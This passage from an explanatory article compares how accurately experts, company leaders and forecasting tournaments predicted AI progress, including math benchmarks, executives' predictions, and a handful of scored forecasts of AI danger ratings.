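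Todd, who writes about AI, also graded the forecasts he made as a member of the expert panel. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He attributes his errors partly to assuming that the faster progress since 2024 would slow down. He would have been more accurate if he had extended the recent trend, as would many people in the 2022 tournament.

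AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd cites the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in which over 1,000 researchers gave about 2054 as their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%, so his logarithmic penalty is 2.66, slightly worse than the tournament experts' penalty for the olympiad.

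Company leaders made the most accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison, but hands-on experience may not be the reason. They see unreleased models months before anyone else, and they decide how much to spend on the next ones, so they can help make their own forecasts come true. Their record also looks worse under strict grading. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. Of the five settled by September 2026, only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true on time. Dario Amodei wrongly predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman each missed with a prediction for the same year.

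The two assessments are compatible because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as wrong, while Todd counts it as nearly right. The Ledger also selects the most attention-getting predictions, which are probably bolder than average. One of its misses came from Geoffrey Hinton, an eminent builder of AI, who expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

### Insight or optimism?

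From 2022 to 2026, AI improved faster than most people expected, so anyone who habitually expects fast progress would have a good record whether or not they understood the technology. The best way to tell insight from optimism is to look at forecasts about things that progressed more slowly than expected.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed forecasts on 69 questions. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Their overestimates were usually large. Across all the questions, the forecasts had no overall bias and were only slightly better than chance. Someone who simply assumed that AI was moving fast would have done well on the benchmark questions and badly on the rest.

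In Epoch AI's review, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts for the next year than the others did. Their forecasts were no more accurate, even though AI progressed rapidly that year. Respondents with later dates did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

None of these comparisons isolates hands-on experience. The tournament's experts included people who study AI risk, the panel's experts are largely economists and policy staff, and Todd's best group consists of executives. To learn whether building AI improves forecasts, researchers would have to record how much time each expert has spent training models and compare that with their forecasting scores. They would also have to account for how closely each person follows the news, since checking a recent graph could have improved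 many of the failed forecasts.

### Has anyone scored forecasts of harm?

Scored forecasts of AI misbehaviour or accidents are very rare. The topics of the tournament's 38 settled questions included AI progress but not harm caused by AI. The closest thing to a scored risk forecast is a set of questions in the AI Digest survey about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities were. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise during 2025:

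| Danger | Change in rating | Median forecast | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The squared errors for the three settled questions are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, an average of 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. So a group that was good at predicting benchmarks did no better than chance on these questions, mainly because it underestimated how much AI could help a novice with biological weapons. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated the same thing.

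Three questions are far too few to support a firm conclusion, and the ratings describe what models could do if misused, not what they did. Still, these forecasters were already unusually worried about AI, and they underestimated the danger here, while critics of worried people would expect them to overestimate it.

More forecasts of harm can be checked soon. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model, which are the numbers a company must keep secret to stop others from running it. The report's publishers will grade this forecast in 2027. One result will reveal little about their judgement, but asking both engineers and laypeople a few dozen such questions would test whose forecasts are more accurate.

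The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. If no AI catastrophe has happened by then, the result will favour the superforecasters over the experts by a ratio of only 1.003 to 1, because even the experts gave it only a 0.35% chance. A question about AGI could separate the groups better. It asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have said by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but only as forecasters of what AI can do.
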